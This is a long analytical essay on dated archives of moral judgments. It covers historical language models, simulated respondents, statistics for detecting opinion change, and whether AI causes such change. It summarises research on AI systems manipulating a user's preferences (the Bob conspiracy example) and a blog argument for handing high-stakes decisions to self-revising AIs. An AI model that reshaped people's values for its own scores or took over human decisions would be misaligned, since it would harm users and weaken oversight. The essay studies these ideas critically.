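SourceForge's *History LLMs* says that models like Ranke-4B can act as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era. Unlike an ordinary witness, a language model was not present at a known time and cannot be asked how it knows what it says.

A model's cut-off date is only the latest date of its training text. TypewriterLM's training text runs from 1700 to 1913, and most of it dates from 1800 to 1900. An answer condemning divorce may therefore reflect the sermons of 1840 more than the opinions of 1913. Someone who compared that answer with a later model's and dated the change in opinion from 1913 could be wrong by decades.

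The training text also represents a narrow group of people. About 97.7 per cent of it comes from books in Harvard's library collections, many of them American. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, preserve the speech of some people who never published anything, but they make up only 0.07 per cent of the text. Göttlich and colleagues discuss a warning by another researcher, Ahmad, that such models reproduce inequalities in what survived, what libraries scanned and which languages they favoured. Luo and colleagues say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", which is a more careful claim than SourceForge's.

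Part of the witness claim holds if it is limited to "textual culture", because a model may be a fair guide to what people printed. Researchers can test this by leaving some old texts out of training, such as every advice column from 1905, and checking whether the model predicts the columnists' verdicts. Testing the model against what the public thought is harder. George Gallup began his national polls only in 1935, so the later versions of Ranke-4B could be compared with polls from their own time, but a model of 1913 could not.

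Until such tests succeed, a historian should treat the model's answer as a lead. If the model defends a broken promise on the grounds that the buyer was rich, the historian should search the old texts for someone who made that argument. A passage making it would be evidence of what a person thought, unlike the model's answer. The same caution applies to comparisons between models of different centuries, such as those in ProgressGym, which the next section covers.

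### A prediction is not a considered judgment

Even a correct prediction of what someone would have answered isn't a considered judgment, because the person has never thought about the question. Nobody can review the answer and endorse it, either. The contributor in the invented record realised only on reviewing the case that the nephew could ring his uncle. A new question might likewise have prompted a thought that appears nowhere in a contributor's record.

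Park and colleagues' participants answered ordinary survey questions, so the results don't show whether a model could predict the outcome of reflection. Researchers could test this with an archive by hiding the reviewed answers and having a model predict them from the first ones. The before-and-after surveys of a Deliberative Poll would allow a similar test.

Simulated contributors are most useful for questions close to those the real contributors were asked, and for deciding which new questions to put to living people. They are least trustworthy for small groups with unusual reasons. A model imitating a member of the community with strict views on promises between relatives may give the majority's reasoning unless the member's own words rule it out. Detailed records can help. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from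 7.9 points with demographic details to 5.2 with interviews and survey answers, which matched the gap in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, which is a concern for an archive of moral views.

### Testing predictions against held-back answers

An archive can measure these errors by hiding some of the answers it already has:

1. **Hold back whole topics.** Before anyone builds a simulation, choose perhaps five of 25 topics at random and lock away every answer and reason on them. Hiding single questions is too easy a test, as the example about sex before marriage shows. Search the remaining records too, in case contributors gave the hidden answers elsewhere.
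2. **Seal the predictions.** Save the model and its instructions, predict the hidden answers of contributors who agreed to be imitated, and time-stamp the predictions before unlocking the answers.
3. **Compare with simpler methods.** These should include the most common answer, a statistical model based on demographic details, and contributors' own repeat answers.
4. **Report errors for individuals and for percentages.** If 60 per cent of people call an act wrong, a model that answers "wrong" for everyone is right about 60 per cent of individuals, but its estimate of public opinion is 40 points too high.
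5. **Report errors for each group, with margins.** Include religious groups and the small communities that the archive oversampled.
6. **Ask something new.** A year later, write questions on fresh topics, record the model's predictions and put the questions to a few hundred contributors.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) shows why the third step matters. It measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted and real results to match. Its model had an error of 4.5 per cent on held-back questions from surveys of a kind it had seen in training. A statistical model based on demographic details had an error of 5.1 per cent, and using the national figure for every group gave 5.6 per cent. The paper's model therefore improved on the national figure by only about one percentage point.

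For the fifth step, suppose that 80 per cent of the 408 members of the small community call the laptop sale wrong, and the model predicts 56 per cent. The error is 24 points, far more than the sampling margin of about 4. Because the community makes up only 0.5 per cent of the country, this error shifts the national prediction by 0.12 points. Readers would not see it in a report that gave only the national error.

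If a model predicts a group's answers no better than always guessing the most common one, the archive should not publish simulated results for that group. It should label any simulated results it does publish and keep them in a separate file, so that nobody later mistakes them for people's answers. Beside them, it should report the model's errors on the new topics from the sixth step, since a question from 2076 will resemble those topics more than the ones the archive already covered.

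## Comparing later views with the record

Suppose an archive shows that 70 per cent of adults in 2026 thought it wrong to back out of the laptop sale, and a new survey in 2036 finds only 50 per cent. The gap could come from chance, less careful answers, a change in who lives in the country, or a change in what the question means to people. Researchers have to rule these out before they can say that anyone changed their mind or ask which year got it right.

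### How big a difference has to be

Two random samples will differ a little even if opinion hasn't moved. The usual threshold is:

*smallest clear difference = 1.96 × √(design effect × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂))*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two surveys, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other departures from simple random sampling increase the variance of a result. With a design effect of 1.5, a sample of 1,500 is as informative as a simple random sample of 1,000. If both surveys have such samples and support is near 60 per cent, the threshold is about 4.3 percentage points.

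A true change of 4.3 points would cross that threshold only about half the time. A change has to be about 6.1 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. If nothing has changed, a researcher who compares 100 questions should still expect about five to cross the threshold by chance, so one striking result from a long questionnaire needs a second survey to confirm it.

Wavering answers cause a different problem, which a bigger sample won't fix. Suppose each person has a settled view but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, the flip rate. If the true share is *p*, the survey will find:

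*observed share = e + p × (1 − 2e)*

| True share who say "wrong" | Flip rate | Share the survey finds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 57% |
| 70% | 15% | 64% |
| 70% | 5% | 68% |

Flips pull every result towards 50 per cent. If the flip rate is 15 per cent in both years, a true rise from 60 to 70 per cent is measured as a rise from 57 to 64, which is three points too small. If the true share stays at 70 per cent while the flip rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent, measured support falls from 68 to 64. The flip rate could rise like this if people answered the first survey at a table with an interviewer and the second on a phone while waiting for a bus. The false drop of four points would fall just short of the threshold here, but in a larger survey it would count as a clear change.

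Repeat answers given a few days apart make a correction possible, because the share of people who contradict themselves reveals the flip rate. Once researchers know *e*, they can reverse the formula:

*true share = (observed share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)*

This correction is only rough because it assumes that everyone flips equally often, which the stability experiments contradict. It also widens the margin of error, so at a 15 per cent flip rate the threshold rises from 4.3 points to about six.

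### Changed minds and changed populations

Public opinion can move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in 2026 a quarter of adults were born before 1960, and 80 per cent of them call the laptop sale wrong, compared with 50 per cent of other adults. The national figure is then 57.5 per cent. If the older group shrinks to a tenth of adults by 2036 and the percentage within each group stays the same, the figure falls to 53 per cent.

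Public opinion can shift without any adult changing their mind, as younger generations replace older ones. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. According to *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, a report from the US General Social Survey, it requires a growing number of people born after some date and a cause that makes them differ lastingly from their elders. That cause still has to be identified. For example, a generation that grew up with chatbots might hold different views because of them.

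Researchers can divide a change into the two parts:

*total change = Σ (change in group's share × its average view) + Σ (group's average share × change in its view)*

Each average is over the two years, and the sum is over all the groups. Suppose the younger group's figure also falls, from 50 to 45 per cent. The national figure then drops nine points, from 57.5 to 48.5 per cent. About 4.9 of those points come from the changing population and 4.1 from the change within the younger group.

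Even that second part is ambiguous. People who were 30 in 2026 will be 40 in 2036, and they may have grown more or less strict about promises with age. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, lists three possible influences: a person's age, the events of the period, and the early experiences a generation shares. They are hard to separate because the survey year and a person's birth year determine their age, so there are only two independent variables for estimating three effects.

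Interviewing the same people at least three times helps show whether a change in their views lasts. If people really change their minds, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first. If they only stray now and then from a fixed view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) develops a test based on this idea and applies it to 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked three groups of Americans between 2006 and 2014.

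That gave 536 sets of answers to check. The fixed-view model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and the changing-view model in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. Only the questions on reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed lasting change in all three groups. An earlier analysis of the same questions, *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found that lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people, and more common on high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

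The test can't show how many people changed, and each group took part for only about four years, all before chatbots. Still, it suggests that when an adult gives a new answer to an old moral question, the new answer probably won't last. If an archive found widespread, lasting changes among adults within a few years, researchers would have good reason to look for an unusual cause.

They would also have to check that the question still meant the same thing, using the measurement invariance tests described for the values surveys. And they would have to check that people hadn't changed their verdict just because laptops had become cheap.

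### Whether AI caused the change

As with the values surveys, two readings alone can't show that chatbots caused a shift. Researchers also need some idea of what people would have thought without AI. Teng and colleagues used conversations about cats and dogs for this in their Hong Kong experiment. Lyu and colleagues used judgments from before the conversations and checked whether their two groups had differed at the start.

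An archive without an experiment can compare people by how much they use AI. Suppose the share who call the laptop sale wrong falls from 60 to 50 per cent among regular users of chatbots and from 62 to 57 per cent among everyone else. The extra five-point fall among users might be due to chatbots. But this comparison involves four percentages instead of two, each based on half as many people. With 750 people in each group in each year and the same design effect, the threshold rises from 4.3 to about 8.6 points. Returning it to 4.3 would require four times as many people. Following the same people in both years would help, because steady differences between them cancel out.

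The groups may also differ in other ways, such as age, and regular users may already have been moving away from strict views of promises. Earlier waves can show whether the two groups were moving in parallel before chatbots arrived. The comparison can also make the effect look too small if users pass on a chatbot's arguments to friends who never use one, because both groups then shift.

Random assignment would give better evidence. Before the 2018 American elections, researchers paid randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and found that they followed less news and became less politically polarised. An archive could likewise pay a random group of its contributors to avoid chatbots for two months, then ask all its contributors the same moral questions. This would measure only a short-term effect, and ten years of chatbot use may have a much larger one.

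### What a real change means

Once researchers establish that moral opinion has changed, someone has to decide how to respond. For example, the committee from the first section, which used an AI system to help draft its principles of fair dealing, might find that they match the opinions of 2036 but conflict with those of 2026.

There is a good case for giving weight to the older view. If a chatbot has slowly changed what someone thinks, the new opinion feels like their own, so they can't find the influence by examining their conscience. Judgments recorded before the influence can provide an outside check. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests using humanity's values as of 2026 to limit how far AI may reshape the world. The commenter argues that if nearly everyone later adopts values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology has probably taken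 over. The commenter also raises the main objection, that past civilisations that set limits based on their own values would have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives.

Slavery is the usual test case. A poll of free adults in the British Empire in 1750 would probably have found that most accepted it. Anyone who treated that poll as authoritative would have had to count abolition as a moral decline. Almost everyone now thinks accepting slavery was wrong, and opinion in 2026 very likely contains errors of the same kind.

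But the history of slavery is also a reason not to trust a view just because it is the newest. Many American slaveholders of the late eighteenth century called slavery an evil but kept people enslaved. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called slavery a "positive good". Many white southerners came to agree, so for several decades the later opinion in the South was worse than the earlier one.

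The example is also less damaging to an archive of considered judgments than to an opinion poll. Slaveholders profited from slavery, so Rawls's conditions would exclude their judgments about it, and an archive that included affected groups would have recorded what enslaved people thought. As early as 1688, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition against slavery, appealing to the rule of treating others as one wants to be treated. A reader with both the percentages and the petition would have known that someone had already raised a serious objection to slavery.

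On a third view, a change in moral judgment should be assessed by how it came about, whatever its date. Opposition to slavery grew partly because the public read accounts by former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass. The claim that slavery was a positive good gained support in states that restricted what people could read, and in 1835 southern postmasters stopped delivering abolitionist pamphlets. This test correctly distinguishes the two changes, while neither rule about dates can.

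Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this idea into conditions for AI systems. Three of them bear on an archive:

- Reflective endorsement: when people look back at the end, they still accept how their views developed.
- Bounded influence: the AI moves people's preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI doesn't increase the factual errors on which people's preferences rest.

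Successful manipulation would meet the first condition, because people would judge the change using the views the manipulator gave them. The second protects bad views as well as good ones, and Kanwal and Tran accept that it is not enough where existing preferences include discrimination or violence. The third applies only to facts, and people who agree on every fact about a broken promise can still disagree about whether breaking it was wrong.

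The cause of a change in moral views doesn't settle whether the new view is right. Another commenter on Dai's essay argues that rich people gave up slavery partly because machines and paid servants made it unnecessary. Even if that is true, slavery was wrong. The history of a change is evidence about whether to trust it, but anyone judging the change also needs to examine the reasons on each side.

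### Why no single moment can be the standard

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a formal version of this problem. Standard methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which can change. Each action the AI takes can affect both the world and θ, so the person's later self may score an action well even though their earlier self would have scored it badly.

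One example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories and scores the first showing at −100. That showing would make him a believer, and he would score each later one at +100. Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps the system's best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system counts only Bob's final opinion, one showing is enough to justify converting him.

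Using Bob's initial opinion instead protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Using the initial opinion as the standard can even change the views it is meant to protect. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet. An AI that follows this original ambition gets him to become one, and keeps encouraging him to continue after he comes to hate the life.

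Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. Six have a close counterpart in a dispute between an archive and the present:

| Whose scores count | Counterpart in 2036 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person's initial ones | The 2026 record decides | Early mistakes become permanent |
| The person's final ones | Opinion in 2036 decides | Successful manipulation counts as success |
| The ones held at each moment | Each year's opinion judges that year's policies | Harm now can be worth it for approval later |
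| The ones the person would have had without AI | People with little exposure to AI decide | People lose any moral improvement that AI could bring |
| One chosen set | A moral theory decides | Someone has to choose the theory |
| All of them, each with a veto | A change needs support from both years | Often nothing is allowed |

The last standard lets the AI act only if no reachable version of the person would rate the result as worse than if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the AI's only option is to do nothing, and Kanwal and Tran expect the same in many real cases. Applied to a whole society, the standard would have let slaveholders veto abolition.

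The examples are simple, and the model describes one person, though Carroll and colleagues think it would extend easily to the combined preferences of a group. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence look welcome. If the story were about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve of the plan they rejected for Bob. An archive of dated verdicts, however accurate, has the same limitation, so a later reader will also need the reasons behind the verdicts and the history of what influenced them to judge whether a change was good.

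### Learning the direction of moral change

Another response is to look for a pattern in past moral change and extend it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that language models trained on today's opinions will repeat them to millions of users and so entrench today's mistakes. Their paper, *ProgressGym*, presents a set of tests for AI systems that try to learn how morals develop.

The data are 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, the researchers trained a smaller and a larger language model to stand in for the people of that time. They put moral questions to each model and summarised its answers as 19 numbers. Two models count as similar if their 19 numbers form a similar pattern. There are three tasks:

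- In PG-Follow, an AI system has to match the values of each century as it arrives.
- In PG-Predict, it sees the values of one century after another and scores more for resembling later ones.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI system also influences the simulated people, and the score depends on whether they end up close to the values of later centuries.

In scoring PG-Predict, the researchers count resemblance to later centuries as progress. A system's score for each century is its highest similarity to that century or any later one, and its total is the sum of these scores. Suppose there are only three centuries. A system with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, from earliest to latest, gets 0.9 three times, or 2.7. A system with the same similarities in reverse order gets 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5, or 2.0, because it most resembles the earliest century instead of the latest.

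Qiu and colleagues tested one method that retrains the system on each century's preferences and two that extend past trends to forecast preferences. The simpler forecasting method looks one century ahead, and the more elaborate one looks two. On PG-Predict, retraining had the best score of any method, 31.7, while the two forecasting methods scored 31.3 and 30.1 with the same training technique. With another common technique, the more elaborate forecasting method scored highest, with 29.5 against 23.3 for retraining. It also had the highest score on PG-Coevolve, 39.0 against 38.6 for the best retraining result. Forecasting therefore had no consistent advantage over retraining, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

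The simulated people are the weakest part. The researchers made them by taking Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and training it further on old text. The resulting models aren't strictly historical, because they started with everything Llama 3 had learned about later centuries. On basic moral questions, the models for different centuries gave very similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models' shared modern origin could produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts cover few cultures.

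Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but their scoring treats resemblance to later centuries as progress, and better models would not fix this. The tests can't show that abolition was an improvement, because they would have rewarded a system for predicting the opposite if history had gone that way. A dated archive could replace the simulated people with real ones and make the forecasts more accurate, but a correct forecast of what people will think in 2076 would not show that they will be right.

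### Whether people should be the standard at all

Wei Dai doubts that human judgment, from any year, is fit to guide powerful AI. Dai lists flaws that more time to think won't necessarily fix, including that people have no workable moral theory, overestimate their skill at philosophy, treat morality partly as a contest for status, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. If Dai is right, agreement between judgments from 2026 and 2036 would be weak evidence that either set is correct, because both could share the same flaws.

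People have somehow made moral progress over a very long time. Dai wants to preserve the conditions for that progress and prevent anyone from gaining the power to end it, and doesn't propose replacing people with machines. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this is close to his own idea of a "Long Reflection", which he thinks should ideally last thousands of years. On either view, an archive is useful mainly because it lets later people see which mistakes their predecessors corrected, and how.

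In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar worries, arguing that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their own values through moral reasoning. The blogger argues that every past society made grave moral errors, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Locking in today's values would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on everyone who came after. If nobody locks them in, they will drift towards whatever spreads best. The blogger thinks careful reasoning by a wise AI is a better guide than either locked-in values or drift.

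According to the post, people would need strong evidence before this transfer that the systems have no hidden aims, reason well about philosophy, have coherent values, remain willing to change them, and have made good decisions when less was at stake. The post also suggests that people might keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens further away.

The argument against freezing today's values is strong. The argument for trusting an AI's revisions holds only under certain conditions, and the argument about philosophy is hard to check. The blogger expects a good system to hold some moral views that people don't, but a subtly flawed system would also hold such views and defend them fluently. Leading chatbots, for example, already favour inaction in moral dilemmas although nobody asked them to, and people could mistake that kind of flaw for wisdom. Surveying professional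 philosophers, as the post suggests, would help only while those philosophers had not learned their standards from similar systems.

A dated archive preserves old judgments without making anyone obey them, so people don't have to choose between freezing values and letting them drift. If an AI system reached a conclusion that the archive's contributors would have rejected, people could ask it to answer each objection the contributors had recorded. They could then judge the answers for themselves.

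### What to do when the archive and the present disagree

The steps below apply to the laptop sale, which 70 per cent called wrong in 2026 and 50 per cent called wrong in 2036. The same steps would work for a committee's principles or an AI system's advice.

1. Check the measurement. Give half of a new sample the exact 2026 question and the other half the current wording, and estimate the flip rate in both years. Twenty points is far more than chance would produce. Flips alone could turn a true 70 per cent into 50 only if everybody answered at random.
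2. Work out who changed. Divide the drop between changed minds and a changed population, and interview as many of the 2026 contributors as possible again. If the drop comes mostly from new generations, look for what shaped them.
3. Look for changed facts. Contributors said in 2026 what would change their minds. Describe the old circumstances to people in 2036, including what $100 was worth, and ask again. If most of them now call the sale wrong, the two years agree about promises and differ only about laptops.
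4. Compare people by their exposure to AI. If the drop is much larger among regular users than among similar people who seldom use it, treat the new view with suspicion until it passes the next two steps. If the drop is the same in both groups, AI is a less likely cause, though users may have influenced everyone else.
5. Read the reasons from both years. In 2026 someone wrote that the uncle had probably stopped looking for another laptop. Find out whether people in 2036 have an answer to this or have just stopped mentioning it. Check too whether they have heard from anyone the 2026 archive left out.
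6. Let people consider both sides. Bring together a random sample, with extra places for people who have had little contact with AI and for surviving contributors. Give them the best reasons from each year without saying which year they come from, and keep chatbots out of the room. DeliberationBench uses the results of such discussions to judge chatbots, and here they would help to judge a change in opinion.
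7. Match the decision to the stakes. If the later view holds up, adopt it and keep the old one on record. If it collapses once people hear the old reasons, go back to the earlier view for now. If people remain divided, follow present opinion on matters that are easy to reverse, since living people have to live with the result. Where a choice would be hard to undo, such as building the new view into an AI system that millions of people will consult, wait and ask again in a few years. In every case, date and seal the decision with the reasons for it, so that people in 2046 can check it in the same way.
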